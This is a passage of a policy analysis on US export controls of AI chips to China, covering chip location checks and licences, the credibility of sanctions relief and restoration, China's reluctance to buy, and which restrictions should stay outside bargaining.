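in 30 days. A licence for that amount would last a busy chip about a month, and an idle chip would not use it up.

Monthly licences would make a chip sale much more like a rental, and so much easier to reverse. In the earlier example, if a sender sold 500,000 chips outright and then restored the restriction, about 414,000 would still be working after two years. With monthly licences, all of them would stop or slow down within a month if the lock held.

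But such licences are still a proposal, and a lock on chips that the target holds for years has to withstand more than a remote check does. The owner might, for instance, try to reinstall older software that lacks the lock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the H100's existing protection against this is secure enough, and says new chips could be needed. A more ambitious design, also still a proposal, would give each chip a protected processor that could enforce many kinds of rule (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

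By December 2026 the checks had reached very different stages:

| Check | State |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections and customer screening | In use |
| Location from reply times | In use on more than 100,000 chips through Nvidia's software |
| Recognising individual chips by a physical "fingerprint" | Research, as in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) |
| Transparency about what rented chips are used for | The Emirati firm G42 is developing a scheme |
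| Regular usage reports to the US government | Proposed; cloud firms already hold the records |
| Random return of chips | Proposed |
| Operating licences on the chip | Proposed |

### Looser limits for chips with built-in checks

A government can reward chipmakers for building in these features. Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed doing so through the AI Diffusion Rule's Low Processing Performance exception, a licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s per company a year. Burga thought the exception would be the weakest part of the system, because a smuggler can register a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, and each new company would have its own allowance.

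He would have cut the allowance to 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, for firms in the places he considered riskier, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. Those firms could still have bought up to the old limit if the additional chips carried a "High Security" certificate. A smuggler with ten shell companies could then have obtained about 2,000 ordinary chips a year instead of 17,000. Any more would have had to be certified chips, which are harder to move or misuse unnoticed.

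Under Burga's draft, a manufacturer seeking a certificate for a chip model would have had to show that the chips had one of two tamper-resistant features. One would let BIS check regularly that the chips had not gone to a forbidden place, and the other would make them much less useful for training if they had. The draft allowed certificates for location checks 60 days after publication and for performance limits after ten months. Exporters would have had to report any sign that someone had defeated the feature, and BIS could have revoked the certificate if the feature no longer met the requirements. Revocation would have lowered the limit only for future sales of that model.

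Burga excludes China and Russia. He thinks every such feature carries some risk of circumvention, above all by a determined state with physical access to the chips. Faking the location of thousands of chips, in his view, would be very hard for a smuggler but perhaps feasible for a government. Avellar and Grunewald are less cautious, rating the same location check as highly effective against adversaries that include state-linked buyers. The difference matters because a relief agreement with China would rely on the checks in the case where Burga thinks they are unsafe. In such an agreement, the checks could support limits on what the sender supplies, but they would be a poor reason to supply much more.

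BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of the text, including several licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster does not list the allowance Burga wanted to amend among the parts that survived, so it has presumably gone. His idea could still be useful for four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November, since all but Brazil were on his list. Officials could process licences for them faster when the chips' location can be verified.

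### A safeguard or a back door?

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to enter or control a device) in the chip. The agency pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. In May, Reuters had reported that one lawmaker, Representative Bill Foster, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding any tracking features, according to Vietnam Star.

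Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Within weeks, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products (OODA Loop, *Nvidia*). When it launched its location software, the company again stressed that there was no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*).

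China's suspicion served its interests, since China was also urging firms to buy domestic chips, but it was not unreasonable. The same licence that lapses when the target breaks an agreement will also lapse if the sender refuses to renew it during a trade dispute or a war. A buyer that cannot inspect a chip's design also cannot confirm that the location feature does nothing else. Being able to switch the chips off more completely will make a sender feel safer selling them, but it will also make a careful target less willing to run anything important on them.

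Some designs would narrow this conflict. With the protected processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a chip could confirm that it is in an allowed area without revealing where. Both governments could examine the software before it goes onto the chips. A lapsed licence could slow the connections between chips, which large training runs depend on, but leave each chip able to serve existing users, so that a hospital's software would keep working through a dispute. These measures address spying and accidental disruption better than they address the basic fear that the sender will use a declared feature for a purpose the agreement did not allow.

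Whether monitoring is disclosed also matters. Iran accepted cameras and seals that it knew about. A secret tracker in a shipping crate may help convict a smuggler, but it also gives later buyers a reason to distrust the declared features. Rented compute largely avoids this problem, because customers know from the start that the provider can close their accounts.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment gave it new urgency (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In July it was expected to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill,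 according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In mid-November it was still one of three chip bills under consideration there.

Besides reply times, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. The chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, nevertheless objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not comment on his account, but its decision two weeks later to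 make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds suggests he was right that tracking is feasible.

If a relief agreement relies on a general law that puts the same location check in every exported chip, China has less reason to think the feature was designed against it than it would under a special arrangement. China could still object to American servers collecting the chips' responses.

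### False alarms and missed violations

Any check can flag a site that has done nothing wrong or clear one that has broken the agreement. Chips often stop responding for innocent reasons. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a stock of 100,000 chips would lose 450 a year, more than one a day, and each would at first look like a chip that someone had unplugged and removed.

Suppose a sender checks 1,000 data centres, ten of which are breaking the agreement. The check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites.

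| | Violating sites | Honest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 990 |
| Flagged | 9 | 20 |
| Cleared | 1 | 970 |

Only 9 of the 29 flagged sites have done anything wrong, even though the check looks accurate. Honest sites are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If the sender restored restrictions at every flagged site, it would be wrong about more than two-thirds of them. If it repeated the check monthly and the errors were independent, about one in five honest sites would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year.

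If a follow-up inspection of the 29 sites has the same error rates as the original check, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of that check, it will confirm about eight of the nine violators and probably clear all the honest sites. However, two of the ten violators will then escape detection instead of one. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is also optimistic, because a forged inventory could mislead both the remote check and the inspector.

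Missed violations are harder to study, since they usually come to light late or not at all. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in early December 2026, after eleven hours of questioning in Congress, that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He said Nvidia had not known. Lawmakers from both parties want to see any warnings the government sent Nvidia about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm, and a Senate committee pressed Huang on 3 December about Megaspeed's purchases (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If officials did send warnings, someone had spotted the problem, and the failure came afterwards.

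The response to a finding should therefore grow with the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using reply times as a continuous check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. An agreement could attach consequences to the same steps. An unexplained gap in replies would lead to a question with a short deadline, and an unsatisfactory answer would lead to an inspection. After a confirmed breach, the sender would cut off supply to that site. It would restore the general restriction only after a large breach or a pattern of smaller ones. A target can tolerate a false alarm that leads to an inspection. Snapback gave the Europeans no such small penalties to use against Iran.

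However, the chips can keep running during a careful investigation. If the target has five days to answer and inspectors then need two weeks, 100,000 H200-class chips can perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The sender can limit this by pausing large training runs at a site as soon as it is flagged, while letting ordinary services continue. If the alarm proves false, the developer resumes from its last checkpoint and has lost less than three weeks.

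## Why promises to relax or to restore are doubted

Inspections deter violations only if the target believes the sender's promises that relief will continue while the target keeps the conditions and end if it breaks them. A target can doubt the first promise because Iran lost its American sanctions relief in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting compliance, and because the United States froze Libya's assets again in 2011 over conduct that the weapons deal did not cover. It can doubt the second because companies that profit from the relaxed trade will lobby their government to keep it.

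A sender that makes relief hard to withdraw will reassure the target, but will also make its threat to restore restrictions less believable. *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, lists this conflict between reversibility and credibility among the main dilemmas of sanctions relief.

### What unreliable relief is worth

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the first doubt can cost. Suppose relief is worth b a year to the target. The target values next year's relief at a fraction d of this year's (the discount factor). Each year there is also a chance q that the sender withdraws relief for good even though the target has complied. The total value of relief is then

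V = b + b × d(1 − q) + b × [d(1 − q)]² + … = b / (1 − d(1 − q))

With b = 10, d = 0.9 and a 5% yearly chance of withdrawal,

V = 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 69.

If the chance is 50%,

V = 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

The sender offers the same relief in both cases, but the target would give up almost four times as much for the reliable version. When relief is unreliable, more than half of its total value (10 out of 18) comes in the first year, so the target does best to take as much as it can immediately, which for chips means stockpiling.

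The threat to restore restrictions deters violations only if restoration is more likely after a violation than after compliance. Suppose the yearly chance that the relaxation is withdrawn is p after a violation and q if the target complies, and V is the relaxation's value to the target at a given chance of withdrawal. The target loses V(q) − V(p) by violating, so a high p deters little if q is also high.

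| | Chance of withdrawal if the target complies | Chance after a violation | Value if it complies | Value after a violation | Loss from violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promises believed | 5% | 90% | 69 | 11 | 58 |
| Relief doubted | 50% | 90% | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Threat doubted | 5% | 10% | 69 | 53 | 16 |

If training a forbidden model is worth 20 to the target, only the first sender deters the target from doing so. The second sender punishes violators just as harshly, but a target that expects to lose its relief soon anyway has little reason to comply.

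The model assumes that withdrawal is permanent, that relief is worth the same every year and that the target knows the chances. It also fits rented compute better than chips sold outright.

### How sanctions have ended

Researchers have not measured q or p directly, but they have studied how sanctions end. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) introduced a dataset of 399 cases, covering all sanctions by the United Nations, the European Union, the United States and regional organisations that were in force in 1990 or began later. The dataset is based on official documents instead of press reports, and records whether each sanction had an expiry date, a scheduled review and stated conditions for ending. Senders had lifted more than 73% of the sanctions by 2018. Sanctions with clear conditions for ending were shorter, and those whose goals changed lasted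 longer.

Many targets got relief without meeting the demands. In an earlier count of 292 cases, *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) found that senders had lifted sanctions in about 85%, but that fewer than half had ended with meaningful concessions, so senders ended more than a third without them. *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a summary by GIGA, the German institute behind the research, puts the share that ended with full compliance at under a third. A target that decides to wait therefore has a fair chance of getting relief without conceding.

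Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, used a competing-risks model, which treats the target's compliance and the sender's surrender as rival ways for sanctions to end and estimates separately what makes each more likely. Targets complied more often when their economies were weak and their politics unstable. Senders gave up more often when they were politically aligned with the target or had a new leader. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama lifted sanctions he had inherited from George W. Bush on 44 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court.

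*Ending Economic Coercion and the Consequences of Sanctions Removal*, a doctoral dissertation, finds that sanctions recur mainly because of politics in the sending country, and not always because of anything the target did after they ended. An election can therefore lead a sender to overlook a violation or to punish a target that has complied. Either change weakens deterrence, which depends on the target expecting better treatment if it complies than if it violates.

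The United States has been especially poor at telling the targets of its sanctions what to expect. In the 2019 data, only 5% of US decisions to impose sanctions included an expiry date, about 10% included a scheduled review, and more than a third stated no clear objective. US sanctions also lasted longest, at eight years on average.

The studies reach different conclusions about monitoring. In the 2023 dataset, sanctions lasted longer if the sender had invested in bodies to monitor them. The dissertation's formal model predicts that sanctions are more likely to end if the sender can check compliance, provided the target finds the promised relief attractive. Both could be right, because senders may set up monitoring bodies mostly for the hardest cases. Attia and Grauvogel also suggest that a sender that has paid for such a body becomes reluctant to give up on the sanctions.

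These are correlations, and senders may write clear conditions mainly when they expect the target to meet them. The totals depend on what counts as a case, as the change from 292 to 399 shows. The dataset also ends in 2018 and covers sanctions, which governments may abandon more readily than controls on a dangerous capability.

### Banks and companies that stay away

Even if the target's government trusts the sender, relief is worth little unless private companies act on it. Almost six months after the main nuclear sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, told nine large European banks that they could do legitimate business there. According to the trade-finance magazine GTR, none had reopened its business lines because they feared breaking the remaining US sanctions. In September, the head of an Iranian private bank said that only small European banks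 had agreed to work with Iran (Daily Sabah, *Iran banking hobbled by Western reluctance*, 2016). Iran's president had said the country needed up to $50 billion of foreign investment a year.

Banks also worried about reversal. *Implementing the Iran deal*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes uncertainty over what would happen to European companies' contracts after a snapback. The EU had promised "adequate protection" for them without explaining what that meant. BNP Paribas had already agreed to pay $8.9 billion for earlier violations of US sanctions. With fines of that size, a bank may stay away even if it thinks reversal is unlikely. Gordon (2025) argues more generally that companies respond to ambiguous rules and heavy enforcement by avoiding even lawful business.

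The law firm Sidley's *Easing or tightening of Russia sanctions… or both?* (2025) also advised companies considering a return to Russia to prepare for sanctions to come back. It noted that the EU's temporary sanctions relief for Syria, introduced in February 2025, included a snapback.

But fear of reversal is only one reason companies stay away. *Foreign Investment in Iran Needs More Than Sanctions Relief*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune, argues that big foreign firms would hesitate even if all sanctions disappeared overnight, because Iran's banking and legal systems do not meet global standards. Syria has a similar problem. Sanctioning countries have lifted most of their sanctions since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, yet Western banks remain reluctant to deal with the country, according to *Syria's Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector* (Domat,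 2026). The Union of Arab Banks says that outside channels have reopened much faster than Syrian banks can use them.

Trade figures suggest that lifting a restriction is less likely to restore trade if the restriction has lasted many years. *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) studied 795 pairs of countries between which complete trade sanctions began and ended from 1950 to 2019. Trade fell by just under 60% on average during the sanctions. It returned to or exceeded its earlier level after sanctions that lasted up to six years, but tended to stay lower after longer ones, perhaps because buyers had settled on other suppliers. The US controls on AI chips for China will be six years old in October 2028. They are much narrower than a complete trade ban, so the six-year figure is at most a hint, but a Chinese company that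 has spent years adapting its software to Huawei's chips may not switch back to US chips either.

If companies stop responding when restrictions are eased, the government that imposed them loses a bargaining tool. The National Interest's *Iran's Post-Sanctions Financial Windfall Was Overstated. What Does That Mean for Policy?* warned that, after the Iran case, banks might decide not to reconnect with other formerly sanctioned countries, which would leave Washington unable to offer those countries meaningful relief.

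### China's reluctance to buy

The Chinese government itself has kept companies from taking up much of the relief on offer. Its planning agency adopted efficiency rules in 2024 that technically bar installations of the H20, as Rhodium Group noted when US sales of the chip resumed in 2025, though Beijing may not have enforced them. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the sales were meant to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", which gives a government that fears dependence a clear reason to refuse the chips.

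Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. According to press reports cited by Tang and Tran, it approved imports selectively and made some approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. It also told companies to buy foreign chips only if strictly necessary.

Deliveries have been small and irregular:

- **February 2026.** The United States had still not approved any H200 exports late in the month, as Triolo records.
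- **July.** More Chinese buyers had US licences, but shipments remained negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.
- **August.** ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report. Each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, reports James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.
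- **November.** Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter.

At the H100's release price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, or roughly 7% of the one million or so that US policy would have allowed. The actual number depends on prices that Nvidia has not published.

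China is turning down chips that it cannot yet replace. US government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity for its Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more by including parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. By July 2025, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million of its much faster Blackwell chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 policy would allow China more than twice as many chips as its own factories would make at comparable quality in 2026. Chinese chips have cornered the home market, as James describes, partly because Beijing restricts foreign ones.

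These small sales also affect the second doubt, whether Washington would restore the restriction. In August, Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), and in November it again left this revenue out of its forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Because Nvidia isn't counting on these sales, it would lose little if the restriction returned, so Washington's threat to restore it is fairly believable. But restoring it would also take very little away from China. If sales grew, China would have more to lose, and Nvidia would have more reason to lobby against restoring the restriction.

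Corporate lobbying against export controls can work quickly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met President Trump on 10 July 2025, four days before the company announced the return of its H20 chip. Rhodium Group concluded that Nvidia had gone from the main target of US technology controls to the main influence on them. American business associations also lobbied against continuing the sanctions on China that followed the killings in Beijing in 1989, arguing that the sanctions damaged US industry.

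### Would China replace American chips anyway?

Triolo argues that the controls sped up China's effort to replace American chips and tools. By his account, Chinese companies lost access to the best American products, the state coordinated investment in replacements, and Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones abroad. The changing rules added to the damage. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the 2022 limits and again to fit the 2023 limits, and Washington restricted the new version each time.

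The model can show why unreliable supply encourages a target to build its own. Suppose a domestic industry would cost 30 to build and would provide 6 a year once foreign supply stopped. Its value as insurance is

6 × [1 / (1 − d) − 1 / (1 − d(1 − q))]

which is about 19 if the yearly chance of withdrawal is 5%, and about 49 if it is 50%. The industry is a waste of money in the first case and a bargain in the second. Once it exists, withdrawal costs the target only 4 a year instead of 10, and the loss from violating in the most favourable case falls from 58 to 23. The sender has permanently lost 60% of its leverage.

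The opposing view is that China values self-reliance for its own sake and would build the industry at any q. Tang and Tran describe Beijing's management of chip imports as part of a long-standing effort to limit foreign dependence, and expect the H200 to be a stopgap while domestic capacity grows. Rhodium Group similarly thinks that China will not let its economy depend on its main rival. It adds that Huawei is working on software to let its own chips run programs written for Nvidia's, much as it kept its phones compatible with Android apps until its own system was ready.

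The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the second view, at least for now. Beijing restricted imports after Washington allowed the H20 and then the H200, which is the opposite of what we would expect if better access made China less interested in substitutes. However, this followed three years of tightening, so it doesn't show what China would have done with steady access from the start. Rhodium Group itself says the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance. ByteDance and Tencent took the chips they could get, which suggests that Chinese companies would depend on American supply more than their government wants.

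The controls probably sped up a policy China already had, and the reversals since then have given Beijing more reasons to continue it. According to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts urged Washington on 9 November 2026 to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. A week later, the United States announced its limits on rented compute. More reliable relief might still change how much Chinese companies buy in a given year, but it is unlikely to stop the investment in Huawei. A country that imposes controls should therefore expect its leverage to shrink over time.

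### Making both promises more believable

Most remedies for one doubt make the other worse.

| Remedy | Doubt it reduces | Doubt it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice before withdrawal | The target's fear of sudden loss | The threat, because the target can use the notice period |
| Relief that is costly to withdraw | The target's fear that the sender will change its mind | The threat, because punishing a breach costs the sender too |
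| Reciprocal deposits | Both, if both sides trust the holder | The target's fear, if the sender can influence the holder |
| Legislative approval | The target's fear of the next president | The threat, if restoring the restriction needs a new law |
| Findings by a third party | The target's fear of an invented breach | The threat, if the third party is slow or deadlocked |

Notice works better if its length depends on the reason for withdrawal. A sender could promise a year's notice if it ends relief for reasons of its own, but only days' notice after a confirmed breach. The target would then have a reason to comply, because it would be safer than if it cheated. The drawback is that in a year, 100,000 rented H200s could do enough computing for about two training runs on the scale of Grok 4, so a sender that expects a war would not want to wait that long.

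**Costs of withdrawal** are less selective. If American cloud companies build data centres especially for Chinese customers, Washington will hesitate to close them whether or not China has complied, so withdrawal becomes less likely after compliance as well as after a violation. This may still be an improvement. In the earlier table, the target loses 16 by violating if relief is reliable and the threat is weak, compared with 7 if relief is unreliable and the threat is strong. But if the sender became so dependent that a breach raised the chance of withdrawal only from 5% to 6%, the target would lose about 4 by violating.

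With **reciprocal deposits**, each government places something valuable with a neutral holder. The target forfeits its deposit if it breaks the agreement, and the sender forfeits its own if it withdraws relief without a breach. A deposit of 20 would increase the target's loss from 7 to 27 if it violated the agreement, even if it thought relief unreliable. A suitable holder would be hard to find. China would be unlikely to leave its deposit in New York after what happened to Libya's money, and Congress might refuse to risk American funds on another body's judgement. The matched suspensions of US and Chinese trade measures need no holder, but either government can end its own suspension even if the other has kept its promises.

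**Legislative approval** protects relief from a change of president, which matters because new leaders often change course on sanctions. To keep the threat of restoring the restriction believable, the law could let the president do so without a vote after a defined breach, but require a vote to withdraw relief for any other reason. The government could still impose a similar burden by another legal route, as the tariffs proposed for Vietnam show. According to Ma, China's tariff commission noted in November 2026 that US officials had repeatedly spoken of replacing tariffs ruled invalid with new ones under a different statute.

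**Third-party findings** can make the threat to restore restrictions more credible, as well as the promise to relax them. If an independent panel publicly announced a breach, a president under pressure from chip companies would find it harder to ignore, and the target could less easily dismiss the finding as a pretext. But governments can easily keep a panel from reaching a decision by refusing to appoint its members, as the case of the UN experts on Iran shows. An agreement could name the members before relief begins and let the sender pause new large training runs if the panel has not reported within, say, fourteen days.

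## Which restrictions should stay out of the bargaining

All of these remedies assume that the sender was right to make the restriction negotiable. Some restrictions guard against another government's hostility, and a sender can sensibly relax them as the hostility fades. Others guard against dangers that would remain even if the two governments were close allies, such as criminals stealing a powerful model. Trading away one of these restrictions would gain the sender a concession but leave the danger in place.

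### Five purposes

| Purpose of the restriction | Does the danger shrink as relations improve? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting a rival's military use | Mostly, but relations may worsen again while the chips still work | Bargaining, if the sender can take the compute back |
| Keeping a lead | Yes, if the lead is protection against a hostile rival | Bargaining |
| Preventing misuse by criminals or third parties | Very little | Safety floor |
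| Slowing unsafe development | Very little | Safety floor |
| Gaining leverage for agreements | There is no separate danger | Bargaining |

American supporters of the controls usually cite military use as their main concern. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, Representative John Moolenaar said that chips must not fuel China's "military modernization or surveillance state". Better relations make China less likely to use a military capability gained from these chips against the United States, but they don't remove the capability.

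A lead in compute is easier to trade because the sender can give up part of it. A sender with seven times the target's compute can let the ratio fall to five and still be ahead.

The dangers of misuse and accidents remain whatever the state of diplomacy. A criminal group could obtain a model that can plan cyberattacks, or a developer could lose control of its own system. Friendly relations reduce these dangers only by making it easier for governments to share warnings and inspect each other's facilities. A government that restricts another country's compute to slow unsafe development should also place a comparable restriction on its own developers. Otherwise, other governments will reasonably see the restriction as a measure against a competitor.

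The sorting can be put as a sum:

risk = h × A + B

The sender's risk is hA + B, where h is the chance that the target turns what it receives against the sender, A is the damage if it does, and B is the expected damage from theft, accidents and criminal use. Suppose A is 100, B is 5, and the sender values the deal at 20. If h is 30%, the risk is 35 and the sender should refuse. If relations improve and h falls to 5%, the risk is 10 and it should accept. But if B is 25, the same improvement only lowers the risk from 55 to 30, and the sender should refuse in both cases. Even if h fell to zero, the risk would still be 25, so the deal can't be justified unless something lowers B.

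The value of h also depends on how long the supply lasts. If there is a 10% chance each year that relations break down, a one-year rental carries a 10% risk of ending up in hostile hands. Chips that stay useful for four years carry a risk of

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

A sender could therefore be right to rent compute to a government but not sell it chips, even if it trusts that government today. Chipmaking machines last even longer than chips, so there is a case for keeping restrictions on them out of the bargaining, although they are dangerous mainly when the government that has them is hostile.

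### Hard cases

Restrictions meant to prevent chip diversion should depend on how well a data centre guards its chips, because a friendly state can still have weak security. None of the five countries that the US rule of November 2026 singled out for diversion is an enemy of the United States, and a warmer relationship with Malaysia, one of the five, would not stop a smuggler there. The rule exempts data centres of companies with US headquarters, using ownership as a rough stand-in for security. A published standard that any operator could meet would be fairer and would give Malaysian firms a way to earn relief.

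The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to this for trained models. The Carnegie Endowment explains that even companies in the most favoured countries could receive models trained on very large clusters only under strict cybersecurity standards.

The opposite case is a hostile state whose laboratories are very well guarded. There B is low and h is high, so the restriction can change with relations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill on chip exports to adversaries, contains an example of a purely political restriction. Its list of countries included Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". American forces captured Maduro the next month, and Venezuela is no longer on the list in a June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

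Many restrictions serve two purposes, and the country imposing them can separate the parts that serve each. In the H200 policy of January 2026, the 50% cap on quantity mainly protects the American lead, while the duty to screen customers helps keep chips from unknown users. A trade deal could raise the cap and leave the screening duty unchanged.

Enforcement is the hardest to keep out of the bargaining, although whether a company has broken export law does not depend on how friendly Washington wants to be with China. Asked about the dispute over blacklisting the cloud firm Megaspeed, President Trump described one side as wanting to be friendly with China and the other as wanting a "blowup", and said "they both are acceptable but they are different views", according to AsiaOne. Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China* cites a July 2025 Financial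 Times report that the administration, while seeking a meeting with Xi, had told the Commerce Department to avoid tough moves against China. A government that relaxes enforcement for such a reason also loses the evidence it would need to judge whether the target country is keeping a bargain.

### Should controls be negotiable at all?

Several senators oppose bargaining over export controls. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that "Trump is the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House replied that it runs "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that Democrats had let technology flow abroad under Biden. Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set export control policy by law. On 3 December,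 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips are going to China, the door must be locked and "the key must be thrown away", according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

That exchange is mostly about who has been tougher, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gives a better argument. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) quotes him as saying that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be at once "permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". The main objection is that a ban nobody can lift gives China no reason to change its conduct. McGuire could answer that the ban works by withholding a capability, so China's conduct hardly matters. That answer is persuasive for chips sold outright, but less so for rented compute that a sender can cut off.

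Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam notes that AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips, while chipmakers profit from the sales. Each group's security argument suits its business interests, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defended chip sales to China by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into building its own. Critics reply that China will take the chips and build its own anyway. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." Supporters can point to Chinese developers' evident preference for Nvidia. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy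 Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, noted that problems with Huawei chips had delayed a DeepSeek model. But Beijing's limits on imports suggest that Chinese companies' preferences will not decide whether China keeps relying on American chips. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop the sales, and a policy of maximising sales makes stopping them harder.

The Carnegie Endowment considers chips a legitimate source of leverage on a broad range of issues. It proposes that Washington press the Gulf states to drop their investments in China's AI and chip industries in return for American chips, and ask India to lower trade barriers and crack down on smuggling. It also notes that officials cannot run dozens of such negotiations at once, since they took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, and that they may accept too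 little in return for leading chips, such as larger soybean purchases. Negotiating with fewer countries and asking for concessions related to the technology would address both problems.

The AI Diffusion Rule offered governments relief from chip restrictions if they adopted American security standards. Elly Rostoum, in an article for CEPA, proposes renewing dialogue with China and setting clear guardrails between military and civilian uses of AI chips. Since restraint is hard to verify, a country imposing restrictions would do better to ask for commitments that an inspector can check.

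Only this kind of exchange, in which the target offers something that lowers B in the sum, allows bargaining over the floor without weakening it. For instance, a sender could lift a limit on the size of a data centre in return for permanent inspectors and better locks. It should not lift the same limit in return for a soybean deal, because the data centre would be just as easy to rob as before.

Others think the controls are self-defeating. Christopher Cytera calls them "ineffective in the medium-term, and counter-productive in the long run", and would tax the sales while they last. He cites Huawei, which developed a coding method for 5G networks by hiring the right academics and spending a great deal of state money. Rostoum agrees that controls "may buy time, but they cannot stop the tide". But a country worried that a technology is unsafe may want that time to develop safeguards. The compute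 shortage also seems to be affecting China. Khawam reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, and named the lack of compute as the main reason.

Beijing rejects the controls in principle. Roll Call reports that, in a statement on the bills before Congress, it said they "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order". On this view, easing the controls only ends a wrong, so China owes nothing in return. Critics can object that China licenses its own exports of rare earths and gallium. Beijing can answer that it banned gallium exports to the United States in response to the chip controls, though that doesn't explain all its measures. Matched suspensions have worked between the two governments partly because neither has to admit that the other's restriction was legitimate.

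### Does trading a control prove it was never about security?

Rostoum criticises the revenue share more sharply, arguing that a company's payment to get round a security restriction "guts" the restriction's strategic purpose. She expects the Dutch government to ask why ASML should give up sales to China while Washington makes money from licences.

Governments often trade security measures, and doing so doesn't show that the measures were never about security. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States agreed to destroy 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Each side gave up missiles to remove the other's, so the treaty reduced the danger that the missiles were there to meet. By contrast, a 15% share of Nvidia's revenue does not reduce the risk of Chinese military use of the chips.

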